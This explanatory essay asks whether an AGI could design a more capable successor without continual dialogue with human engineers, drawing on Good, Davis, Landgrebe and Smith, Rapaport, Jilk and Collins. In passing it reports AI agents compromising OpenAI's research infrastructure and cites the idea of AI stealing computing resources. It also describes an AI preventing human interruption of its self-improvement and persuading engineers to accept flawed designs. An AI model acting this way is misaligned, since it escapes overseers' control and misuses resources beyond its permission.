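# Can an artificial general intelligence design a more capable successor without continual dialogue with its human designers?

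## What would it mean for an AI to design its successor alone?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. That work includes designing AI systems, so an AGI should be able to design another one. A successor is a new or modified AI system that is more capable than the AI system that designed it. If each successor designs a more capable one, and the series sustains itself, the result is an intelligence explosion. Writers on computing have discussed this prospect since the 1960s. It has recently become a practical matter because the leading AI companies now use their models to do much of the work of building the next ones.

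One objection to this prospect is that an AI improving on itself would still have to work with human engineers in ordinary language. Continual dialogue means repeated two-way conversation of this kind during the design work, and the dialogue requirement is the claim that an AI cannot get a better successor built without it. If the claim is true, a runaway series of AI systems either cannot begin or cannot go faster than people can talk, judge and approve.

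### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

1. Suppose that people build one ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is far better at it than any person.
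3. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine could do the same in its turn, and human intelligence soon falls far behind.

Good left parts of this argument implicit. The third step works only because people designed the original machine, so a better designer than people should be able to improve on it. The repetition in the fourth step is also implicit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes it as one AI creating a second, which creates a third, each better at AI research than the last. Even then, the gains might shrink from one machine to the next until they become negligible. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the condition that would prevent this, the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a matching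 increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Whether the thesis holds is a question for growth models, and it remains open with or without human involvement in the design.

Good does not argue that the machine would work unaided. He assumes it in the second step, where he treats designing a machine as an activity that one mind can carry out from start to finish, like proving a theorem. But a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity could still gain from their help. It could not work out by intellect alone what its engineers want the next machine for, since that is a fact about the engineers. It would also need chips, electricity and people's consent to use them, which intellect alone does not provide. Good also compares the machine with a single person, while a modern AI system is built by a large organisation whose members each know things that the others don't.

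Good considered one way the series might fail to start, taken from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit "by acquiring new equipment", but he did not discuss who would supply the equipment.

Good gives people a role mostly before the intelligence explosion. The machine must handle ordinary language very well so that its instructor can teach it quickly and it can later teach the instructor. Its education resembles a child's, with reward and correction. Until an ultraintelligent machine existed, Good expected the best intellectual feats to come from people and machines working very closely together. After that, he wrote, "Later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines". He had already described this handover in *The Social Implications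 of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), in which people would educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and then "ask it to design a far more economical and larger machine".

An editor of the book that contained the 1962 essay expressed some doubt, writing that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very hard fields because they can draw clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, which is a weak example today, but the argument is an early appeal to tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that its holders have not written down and perhaps cannot.

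### What building an AI system involves

The AI systems that companies now sell are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers. A training program adjusts these numbers over many examples and practice tasks until the output is good. Because engineers don't write the abilities in by hand, designing a successor largely means designing a training process, which somebody must then run on expensive machines to build the successor.

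For example, an AI at such a company might think of a new training method in which the next model practises on problems it sets for itself. The table shows the steps from the company's wishes, through this proposal, to the finished model.

| Stage | The work | What the AI might need from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Settle what the next model should do better, and at what cost | Word of whether the engineers want a stronger model, a cheaper one or a safer one |
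| Idea | Think up the method and choose it over its rivals | Memory of similar methods that engineers tried and dropped |
| Code | Write and debug the training program | Little, unless the company's software has quirks that nobody documented |
| Data | Collect or generate examples and practice problems | Access to private data, and a view on which problems are worth practising |
| Computing power | Reserve a large number of chips for the run | Consent from whoever controls the chips and pays for the electricity |
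| Training run | Start the run, watch for faults, step in when something breaks | The experience of engineers who have seen large runs go wrong |
| Testing | Measure whether the new model is better, and whether it is safe | A verdict on qualities that no automatic test captures |
| Decision to use | Release the model, hold it back, or set it to work on the next one | Approval |

Researchers divide this work into stages in different ways. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (AI R&D) into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It notes that overseeing a large training run takes rules of thumb and on-the-spot interventions, so this work probably relies on tacit knowledge. Its stages do not include the decision to release a finished model. The research group Epoch AI lists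 six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies Epoch AI's phases to the coding agents used at OpenAI, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. Between January and August 2026 the agents' work grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. That fraction may understate their role in planning, because it is measured in text, and a decision takes far less text than a program. More tellingly, OpenAI reports that people still choose the research goals, select which ideas and findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

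Claims that an AI did research "by itself" usually concern the middle rows of the table. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people supplied the objectives, infrastructure, means of evaluation and resources for both The AI Scientist, which takes a study from idea to manuscript, and AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from cases where people do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it, so the term alone doesn't show whether an AI worked without people. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes a stricter standard in *When AI builds itself*: an AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In mid-2026 Anthropic said that it had not reached that point.

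### Knowledge, judgement and permission

The AI with the new training method has to find out what its engineers want. Suppose they asked for a "better" model, and the method would raise scores in mathematics but double the cost of running the model. Whether that counts as better depends on preferences the engineers may never have stated. The engineers may also remember that a similar method failed last year, for a reason nobody recorded. In both cases the AI depends on people for knowledge. It can depend on them less as it learns more, and it can learn without conversation. For example, it might find the answer in old documents or rediscover the fault by experiment.

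It also has to find out whether the method works. A program can check the new model's answers in mathematics, but the soundness of its advice is harder to measure. The company may have to rely on people who read the advice, and the AI then depends on their judgment. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines a self-improving system as one that helps produce a version of itself or its output that is better according to some evaluator. The evaluator may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, another AI or a person. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement is the lack of evaluation that can grow as fast as the AI systems do.

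Engineers can judge a new model for two purposes, which are easily confused. If they are checking its advice for factual errors, a more accurate checker could replace them. But if the aim is a model whose manner the engineers like, their judgment is the standard, and a substitute can only predict it. Chen and colleagues add that somebody must choose what is worth evaluating, a problem that better checking does not solve.

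Finally, the AI needs to know whether it may run the method, which depends on people giving permission. They may give or refuse it regardless of how good the method is. A manager may reject a method because another project needs the chips, even if everyone agrees the method is good, or approve one that nobody has tested. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, regardless of whether the training methods worked.

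Greater intelligence may help an AI act without permission, though it does not entitle the AI to do so. Requiring permission limits an AI only as far as people can enforce a refusal. Yudkowsky observes that a rational agent looks for ways around an obstacle, and that for some AI systems these might include stealing poorly defended computing resources.

Confidence, meaning people's readiness to act on an AI's design, involves both judgement and permission. It is warranted if it is based on good evidence that the design does what its proposer claims. People can be confident without such evidence, and in 1962 Good joked about this. He expected political and economic advice from machines to be effective provided that it was sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

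### How strong is the requirement?

In its strongest form, the dialogue requirement is the claim that it is logically impossible for any AI, however capable, to get a better successor built without continual dialogue. A single coherent counterexample would refute this claim. For example, an AI might correctly guess what its engineers want, test the new training method with automatic checks, and have standing permission to use a thousand chips as it sees fit. This scenario seems coherent, so anyone who defends the claim has to show that the scenario is logically impossible.

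A more modest claim is that dialogue is necessary in practice for now, given today's AI systems and companies. This is an empirical claim about the present, so experience can overturn it. OpenAI reports that over a recent six-month period, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This doesn't show that the help was indispensable, because engineers also step in to save time, and the remaining tasks succeeded without intervention.

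The weakest claim is that an AI could design its successor alone, but would find a better training method, or find one sooner, if it discussed its ideas with engineers.

If dialogue with people is logically necessary for designing a successor, an intelligence explosion can never happen without them. If it is necessary only in practice, an explosion without people can't happen until AI systems or companies change. If it is merely helpful, one could happen without it. Permission is harder to place on this scale because its strength depends more on institutions than on the AI. A law requiring a human signature on every large training run would make people necessary in practice, however capable the machines became, for as long as governments kept the law and could enforce it.

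### Instructions, conversations and human writing

Good's machine receives one instruction at the start and then works without further guidance. The engineers who write the instruction have to foresee what will matter. If the new training method makes the model better at mathematics but worse at following orders, the instruction may not cover that tradeoff, and the AI would have to guess. In a dialogue, it could report the result and ask, and the engineers could base their answer on results that nobody had when the work began.

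Anthropic describes an April 2026 project in which people gave instructions to a group of Claude agents but had no continual dialogue with them. The people supplied an open problem in AI safety and a rubric for scoring solutions. The agents then proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another throughout.

A single approval at the end is not continual dialogue either. Chen and colleagues distinguish work with a human "in the loop", where a person reviews each change, from work "on the loop", where an automatic signal guides the improvement while people audit the outcome and control its release. In a closed loop, nobody reviews anything. Nearly all the research they survey has a human on the loop. An AI working this way depends on people for judgement and permission, but it may hardly talk with them.

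The difference between instruction and dialogue matters for speed. An instruction takes the same amount of human time whether the work that follows lasts a day or a year, while dialogue takes more with every exchange. Suppose that the AI must ask its engineers 200 questions, one after another, and wait two hours for each answer. It will spend 400 hours waiting, or nearly seventeen days, however fast it runs. Those days add to the generation time, the time from one AI system to the successor it helped to design. Answering the questions is then a human bottleneck, a step that only people can do and that limits the speed of the whole process.

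An AI could design its successor without consulting anyone and still owe nearly everything it knows to people, because its makers trained it on a vast amount of human writing. Its idea for a training method probably recombines ideas from published papers. It learned what engineers want by reading what they have written, and it may have learned what good work is from human ratings during training. Saying that such an AI works alone can only mean that people don't help it during the design.

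Even systems that learn without human examples depend on earlier human work. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* cites AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from the company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself millions of times, with no records of human games. It surpassed earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. But people had invented the game, defined winning, written the learning program and paid for the computers.

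Relying on existing human writing does not slow the AI down, because it has already learned from that writing. The reliance would hold back a series of successors only if each generation needed new writing from people. The limit would then be how quickly people write things worth learning from, and an AI could reach it without ever having a conversation.

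## Why was it thought that an AI would have to keep talking with its designers?

Until a few years ago, computers handled ordinary language so badly that the dialogue requirement looked like a reason why an intelligence explosion could not begin. If an AI had to design its successor in conversation with engineers, and machines could not converse, there would be no successor. Sceptics about machine intelligence put most of their effort into showing that machines could not converse, but one of them, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, doubted that an AI would need to talk with people to design its successor.

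### Davis on doing without language

In *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis (2013) asked whether machines were close to surpassing human intelligence, a point often called the "singularity". He wrote the essay for a collection in the magazine Ubiquity (Applied Abstractions, *ACM Ubiquity's Singularity Symposium*, 2014). Most of it describes how far computers then fell short of people at seeing, understanding language and reasoning about everyday situations. In the last part, Davis asked whether machines might reach a singularity without these abilities.

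Davis took seriously the possibility that a machine could be superintelligent without a command of human language. He wrote that if bees judged people by their skill at finding pollen and reporting where it is, they would be unimpressed, and that people may be making the same mistake when they judge machines by their use of human language. He could imagine superintelligent computers discussing abstract ideas among themselves without it. Most accounts of a singularity, however, have machines mastering science and technology. Davis thought ordinary language might be irrelevant even for that, "useful only for communicating to such humans as remain", but that the machines would have to understand the real world.

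His argument has four steps:

1. In most accounts of a singularity, machines master science and technology.
2. Mastering them takes an understanding of the real world roughly like the one people have.
3. Computers have very little of this understanding, and researchers do not know how to supply it.
4. So a singularity is not close, and machines are unlikely to reach one by skipping this understanding, even if they can skip language.

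Davis illustrated the missing understanding with Wolfram Alpha, a program that answers factual questions. It could work out how far Jupiter was from Mars on a given day in 1604, but not whether a lunar eclipse ever comes one day before a solar eclipse. This never happens, because lunar eclipses occur at full moon and solar eclipses at new moon, about two weeks apart. The program had all the necessary data and formulas but no way to combine them. No program of the time could determine whether a bottle or a pitcher is bigger from being told that milk poured from the bottle makes the pitcher overflow.

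Davis thought that machines were bad at language largely because they lacked this understanding. In the sentence "I poured milk from the bottle to the cup until it was full", "it" means the cup. If "full" becomes "empty", "it" means the bottle. People can tell which is meant because they know what happens when milk is poured, even though the grammar is the same in both sentences.

Today's language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, answer questions like these easily, so Davis's claim about what computers lack is out of date. He saw little reason to believe that the limits would last another couple of decades, and even less to believe that they wouldn't. But he thought it very unlikely that computing power, large data sets and small improvements in technique would bring a radical change. Much of the change has since come from computing power and data, together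 with the transformer, a new network design from 2017.

Davis brings people into his account only at the very end, in what he calls a fantasy. He imagines a civilisation in which computers consult people as seers, who are slow and mostly stupid but have a mysterious gift for interpreting images and reasoning about the real world. He bases this on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service through which programs can pass small tasks to paid workers. He never argued that a machine would need engineers' advice or would have to win their confidence.

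A computer system can depend on people for knowledge with hardly any conversation. Davis mentions a project that needed a judgement computers could not make, which was whether a satellite picture of desert showed a building. A person looked silently at twenty pictures a second while a machine recorded their brain activity, and a spike in the recording marked each picture that showed a building.

### The case for continual dialogue

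The dialogue requirement therefore needs premises that Davis did not supply. There are two separate arguments for it. One is about technical collaboration:

1. A good design depends on things that only the engineers know, such as what they want the successor for and why earlier attempts failed.
2. They have not written much of this down, and they often notice that it matters only when they see a particular proposal.
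3. So the AI has to put proposals to them and take up their answers, repeatedly, for as long as the design work lasts.

The other is about confidence:

1. The engineers control the chips and will not build a design unless they have confidence in it.
2. They gain confidence by questioning the designer and getting answers they can follow.
3. So the AI has to explain and defend its design to them in ordinary language.

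The two arguments are independent. An AI that somehow knew everything its engineers knew would not need to ask them anything, but it might still have to persuade them. If the engineers agreed to build whatever passed an automatic test, the AI would not need to persuade them, but it might still need to ask what they wanted the test to measure.

Neither argument rules out an intelligence explosion if the AI can converse. To rule one out, a sceptic must also argue that machines cannot converse well enough.

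The philosopher Barry Smith (2023) argued in *ChatGPT* that machines could rule the world only if they were very good at communicating with people, such as those who control armies or supply munitions. He was writing about conquest, but a machine designing a successor would also depend on people, including those who supply chips and electricity. Smith thought that machines would never communicate well enough, because they would have to predict human behaviour reliably. His example was banks' telephone systems, which he called miserable after fifty years of work by engineers.

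### Landgrebe and Smith's argument that machines cannot converse

Smith had worked out the reasons with Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, put their case as a short chain of reasoning:

1. There can be no mathematical model of the behaviour that occurs in human dialogue.
2. So there can be no computer program that carries out such a model.
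3. An AGI would have to be able to reproduce this behaviour.
4. So there can be no AGI.

If they are right, there will never be an AGI, so nobody needs to ask whether one could design its successor alone.

Some researchers had accepted dialogue as good evidence of general intelligence but denied that an AGI must be capable of it. Landgrebe and Smith replied that attempts to define intelligence without reference to people soon turn into speculation. One such definition, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, would count a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons as intelligent because it can reproduce in a compost heap.

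They also argued that an AGI without dialogue would be of little use. A robot that moves goods has to understand instructions and warnings, and a machine that answers the telephone has to hold a conversation. But they made an exception for intellectual work such as processing insurance claims, which they wrote normally requires only an exact understanding of the documents, not dialogue. Much of designing an AI system is similar, since it consists of reading papers, writing code and interpreting test results. Their examples therefore support the dialogue requirement less than their conclusion suggests.

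They set a high standard for dialogue. The machine must be able to converse for any length of time without the person making allowances for it. Besides answering questions, it must speak aloud and see the person's face and gestures.

Landgrebe and Smith saw three obstacles to building such a machine.

**No fitting model.** Many mathematical models of processes that unfold in time assume the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present one and not on how the process got there:

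P(next state | present state and all earlier states) = P(next state | present state)

Conversations don't work like this. In one of the paper's examples, Mary says something in the seventh round of a conversation that makes sense only in light of the third. It reminds Jack of an experience she knows nothing about, and his reply, which draws on that experience, surprises her even though it is coherent to him. Landgrebe and Smith also rejected the other standard tools. Differential equations can handle only a few variables, and economists' models of share prices assume that each change is independent of the past.

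A program that learns from examples does well on new cases that resemble those examples. But people can talk about anything they have experienced, read about or imagined, so no collection of recorded conversations could cover the possibilities. Even a pause means something different at a memorial dinner than at a cocktail party.

Speakers leave out whatever they expect the listener to fill in. A linguist wrote fifteen lines trying to spell out everything meant by "Go anywhere today?" and still did not finish. "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall" refers to France if British tourists say it, and perhaps to Texas and Louisiana if truck drivers from Oklahoma do. A recording contains the words but not the interpretation, so Landgrebe and Smith concluded that a machine could not learn the interpretation from recordings.

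The technology of the time seemed to support them. They reported that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test correctly. A typical question was which US state is the largest by land mass. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce gave bland replies and became less coherent as a conversation went on. They called it "magical thinking" to expect proper use of language to emerge from more storage and computing power.

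Yet GPT-2 already avoided part of the first obstacle, because it predicted each word from the words before it. Its successors do the same over much longer stretches of text. When such a model replies in the seventh round of a conversation, the third round is still part of its input. The model has no access to Jack's private memories, but Mary doesn't either, and she can still talk to him.

Unspoken content is also a less absolute obstacle than it looks. Landgrebe and Smith themselves noted that people reveal their interpretations indirectly, through what they say next. A large collection of text contains many replies, and a model can learn from them how people usually take a remark. Experiments would have to show whether it could learn enough and whether it could cope with the endless variety of human conversation.

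### Rapaport's reply

In 2022 Landgrebe and Smith extended their argument in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argued that human intelligence comes from a complex system, by which they meant one whose parts affect each other in changing ways, so that no equations reliably predict its behaviour. Building an AGI would require a mathematical model of this system, which they argued nobody could ever obtain. They also described mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so a machine that mastered language would refute their argument.

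William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, made two main objections in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). The first was that Smith and his co-author had examined the known types of mathematical model and found that none fits, but had not shown that no other type could exist. They would need to show this to prove impossibility. Rapaport gave a small example of how easily such a survey can miss something. The book says that a computer can handle three types of logic, and he named three more, including relevance logic, which had featured in AI research at his and Smith's university for some forty years.

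Smith's own comments on the book suggest that he was making a forecast about mathematics. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) quotes him as saying that overcoming the barriers "would require a revolution in mathematics" more significant than the invention of calculus. "We are not holding our breath," he added. Such a forecast may be reasonable, but it is weaker than a proof. Rapaport's objection shows a gap in the case for impossibility without giving any reason to expect the revolution.

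Rapaport's other objection was that Landgrebe and Smith demanded perfection where none is needed. They wanted self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard human drivers don't meet. They also held that machines fail at conversation because no model can predict what people will say. Rapaport questioned why prediction should be necessary, since people don't predict each other exactly either, and an AI with a partial model might converse imperfectly but well enough. He distinguished emulating a person, which means following the same internal procedure, from simulating one, which means getting the same results by any route. He thought most AI researchers need only simulation.

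This objection is stronger when the AI is designing a successor. Suppose an engineer wants the next model to be cheaper, and the AI takes this to mean cheaper to train when the engineer meant cheaper to run. If the AI then describes its plan, the engineer will probably notice the mistake and correct it. The AI only has to understand the correction and change the plan, without foreseeing the correction or reading the engineer's face.

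### What happened when machines learned to talk

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of conversation, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran two randomised, pre-registered versions of it on separate groups of participants. Each judge talked with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. If judges could not tell the difference, they would choose the machine about half the time.

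| System | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instruction | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked LLaMa about as often as the people it competed with. The two baseline systems did significantly worse than chance.

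The test measures how human a system seems to the judges, which is only partly related to how well it converses. ELIZA follows simple rules and could not discuss a training method for a minute, yet it did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system. A system that makes no effort to seem human can fail the test and still be good to talk to.

A stricter experiment gave the opposite result. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's original instructions as closely as they could and applied normal scientific standards where he had left details open. Only one participant mistook the language model for a person, and Temtsin and colleagues concluded that claims of success were premature. The two results are compatible because this experiment used GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5. Together they show that success depends on the model and the rules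 of the game.

Neither experiment meets the standard that Landgrebe and Smith set in 2019, since the machines did not have to speak aloud or watch anyone's face, and the conversations in Jones and Bergen's test lasted only five minutes. But whether a machine can pass for human hardly matters for designing a successor, because the engineers know they are talking to an AI. They need it to report a problem clearly, understand the answer and remember it an hour later. OpenAI's coding agents are closer to this situation, since they often finished long tasks with some help from people.

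The progress of language models also resolves part of the dispute between Rapaport and his opponents. Rapaport had allowed that progress might come from an unknown type of mathematics, but it came from statistical learning from recorded text, a familiar method that Landgrebe and Smith had considered and rejected. An anonymous reviewer of their book for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) made the same point with the words attributed to Galileo, "and yet it moves". The reviewer judged that language models had mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning, but that their use of language in context remained in doubt.

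### Landgrebe and Smith's later answers

Landgrebe and Smith have not changed their conclusion. In their first answer to the new models, *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they argued that fluent output is not understanding. People mean something by their words because they have intentions, and writing preserves only a trace of these in the arrangement of symbols. In their view, a language model learns this arrangement, and any meaning in its output comes from the human reader. The output can be very convincing when the question resembles the training text, but otherwise the model may invent things, such as journal articles or entire valleys in Switzerland.

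Even if this is correct, it may not matter much to an engineer. Whether a training method works doesn't depend on whether the AI that proposed it meant anything by the proposal. A lack of understanding would hold back the design work only if it led to mistakes, and engineers can look for mistakes without settling what meaning is. One such mistake is inventing facts, which is serious if the AI is reporting the results of an experiment.

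The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and still has a chapter on why machines will not master human language. In their most recent paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith put more weight on the mathematical concept of ergodicity and argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

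They illustrate the idea with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a player who wins and loses equally often shrinks at a compound rate of about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After a hundred rounds, a typical player has about half a percent of the original stake left, while a few very lucky players raise the average across all players to about 130 times the stake.

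A language model learns from past text. If people keep saying and doing new things, a low error rate on past text does not guarantee a low error rate later. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machines will never cope with open-ended situations as people do.

However, a model may do well on new conversations even though no theorem guarantees it. Landgrebe and Smith's example of a gamble is non-ergodic, yet a single line of arithmetic describes it completely. They warn that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, but it shows that non-ergodicity alone does not make a process impossible to model. Their argument therefore has to rest on the complexity of human beings, which is where Rapaport found the gap.

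They also make the testable prediction that machines will fail if researchers keep renewing their tests with material absent from the training data, because machines will not be able to cope with sequences of words they have never encountered. In the same paper, they acknowledge that models show measurable, though more modest, performance on tests designed to exclude familiar material, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction. Models' ability to hold ordinary conversations is also hard to reconcile with it, since most exchanges of any length contain sequences that nobody has written before.

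In much of the paper, Landgrebe and Smith attack benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to show progress. They report that OpenAI gave up one well-known programming test in February 2026, after it audited 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed problems rejected correct programs, which makes it look worse. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests do not show that a capability is absent, and say it would be a mistake to treat them as evidence that AGI is impossible.

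They repeat that conversations create contexts and shifting intentions that AI models cannot emulate. They now accept that language models partially model a complex system, well enough to produce mostly correct syntax, but deny that anyone could model the whole of human cognition. This leaves open how much of human cognition a machine needs to discuss a training method. A footnote in the paper suggests that it may need rather little, because there they describe language models as very effective in software engineering, provided that someone carefully reviews their output. Under that condition, people must still judge the work, whether or not they talk with the machine while it works.

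### The need to talk

Once machines can hold a technical conversation, the arguments from collaboration and confidence no longer imply that an intelligence explosion can't begin. They may still limit its speed, because an AI that can ask clear questions without a specialist to translate still needs somebody to answer them.

An AI that explains itself well gives engineers a better chance of finding the weak point in a design, but it can also persuade them to accept a bad one. Landgrebe and Smith observe that public rankings in which users choose between two chatbots' answers seem to measure how persuasive the answers are to typical users, rather than how well the systems perform in long and consequential tasks. Engineers are not typical users, but they have limited time, and it is easier to check that an explanation is clear than that it is true.

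The Astral Codex Ten reviewer also pointed out that people often build things they do not fully understand. People may therefore be able to build intelligent systems that are too complex for anyone to formally guarantee their safety. Engineers would then have to base their confidence on other evidence, and might want to question the AI more closely before building its design.

The case for collaboration depends on the engineers knowing things they have not said. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith gave unspoken content as a reason machines could not converse. But a machine that can converse has a reason to talk with its engineers, because asking is the ordinary way to find out what they have left unsaid.

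## Could written records or other AI systems replace the human partners?

Instead of asking engineers what they have left unsaid, an AI might learn it from papers, code and old messages, by experiment, or by working with other AI systems. If these substitutes are good enough, the AI no longer needs people as a source of knowledge, though it may still need their judgement and permission.

### Language as a way of doing without people

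Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, asked what an AI would need in order to sustain an intelligence explosion that people could not control. He set two conditions for every AI in the series:

1. It must aim to build a more intelligent successor, and be able to do so without human help.
2. It must be able to prevent others, including people and earlier AI systems, from interrupting the work.

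He took the pattern from nuclear weapons. Enough of the neutrons from each split atom must split other atoms, and the reaction must get far enough before its energy blows the material apart.

Jilk argued that an AI could meet neither condition without a grasp of language much like the human one, which includes connecting words to experience. A person connects the word "bank" to many overlapping experiences. Seeing a certain building brings the word to mind, and the word brings to mind money, a mortgage statement or the bank's website. People also use these connections to imagine what would happen if they did something.

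An AI that needs human help cannot meet the first condition, because people could end the explosion by withholding that help. To do without it, the AI needs people's knowledge, which exists outside their heads mainly as words, diagrams and manufactured objects. It is very hard to work out from an object alone how somebody made it.

Jilk's example is the speed of light. Suppose that an AI has all the equations of physics and a thorough explanation of them. Many of the equations contain the speed of light, so the AI has to know what light is. People could point to the sun, lightning and fire, but the AI would have to generalise from these examples, recognise the instruments that detect light and picture how they work. The words in the explanation refer to yet more things in the world. A programmer could type in the number, but the AI would still need the same help with every other concept in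 the explanation.

Jilk concluded that an AI without language would have to reproduce "a substantial fraction of human knowledge from scratch" before it could build a successor. It would have to learn how objects move, make tools, refine minerals and eventually manufacture semiconductors, without knowing in advance that it needed any of these. Humans took about 100,000 years to do this. Jilk expected an AI to be faster, but still much too slow for an intelligence explosion. He could not rule out an enormous shortcut, but he thought that an AI that had skipped so much would be easy to stop. To meet the second condition, it would have to foresee how people might act against it, including by deceiving it.

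Davis had thought that superintelligent machines might do without human language. Jilk argued that an AI needs language so that it can read what people have written and then work without them, whereas the dialogue requirement treats language as a means of working with them. Progress in language models therefore lets an AI consult its engineers, but it also removes what Jilk saw as a great obstacle to leaving them out. He expected a human-like command of language to be a warning sign of superintelligence, though he did not think it would be enough on its own.

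One objection is that an AI might improve only its software, and so not need to understand the physical world. Jilk answered that such an AI would have no effects outside the computer and could not obtain more computing power than people had provided. The first claim now looks weak, because a company that improves a model's software can put it to work for customers straight away. The second claim still holds unless the AI can persuade, pay or trick people into supplying more chips.

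### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

Even an AI that reads perfectly can learn only what somebody has written. Reading was not enough for the laboratories that the sociologist Harry Collins studied in *The TEA Set* (1974). They were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. He later visited the North American laboratories that had passed the technique on. The laser was neither large nor very expensive, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

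Several laboratories had tried to work from the considerable existing literature on the subject. Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a working laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on somebody from one.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what the papers left out. A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins the capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire may be. The capacitor was heavy, so newcomers put it on the bench. This made the wire too long, which gave it too much inductance (opposition to sudden changes in current), and the laser did not work. People who had seen a working laser knew to build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

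Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing knowledge. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. In other cases, the builders did not know what mattered. One had four mutually contradictory theories of how the laser worked.

Conversation did not always solve this problem, because the people who had built the laser could pass on their own mistakes. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this advice found the electrodes impossible to make. But another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

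Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without personal contact. A British and a French laboratory were in fact no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. But a lack of tacit knowledge can delay even expert researchers for a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of sapphire that Western scientists took twenty years to repeat, partly because they lacked the know-how.

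Reinvention was possible partly because success was obvious. Collins told Physics Today that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. He found no such clear sign of success among the physicists building the first gravitational-wave detectors. They disagreed about whether a good detector ought to be detecting anything, so repeating the experiment could not settle who was right. An AI designing a new training method can get a clear sign of success from a mathematics test, and can keep trying until the score goes up. If it is trying to build a model that gives wiser advice, it may be more like the gravitational-wave physicists, with no agreed way to tell whether it has succeeded.

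### What AI engineers leave unwritten

AI research should be easier than laser building to learn from records. A program is a text that a computer follows exactly, and training runs produce logs automatically. An AI inside a company might also be able to read the engineers' messages to one another.

Published AI papers leave out a great deal. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, checked 23 papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4%. Of the gaps, 26.2% were missing hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how quickly the model adjusts to new examples. Papers also tend to leave out failed experiments, so other researchers waste time and money repeating them.

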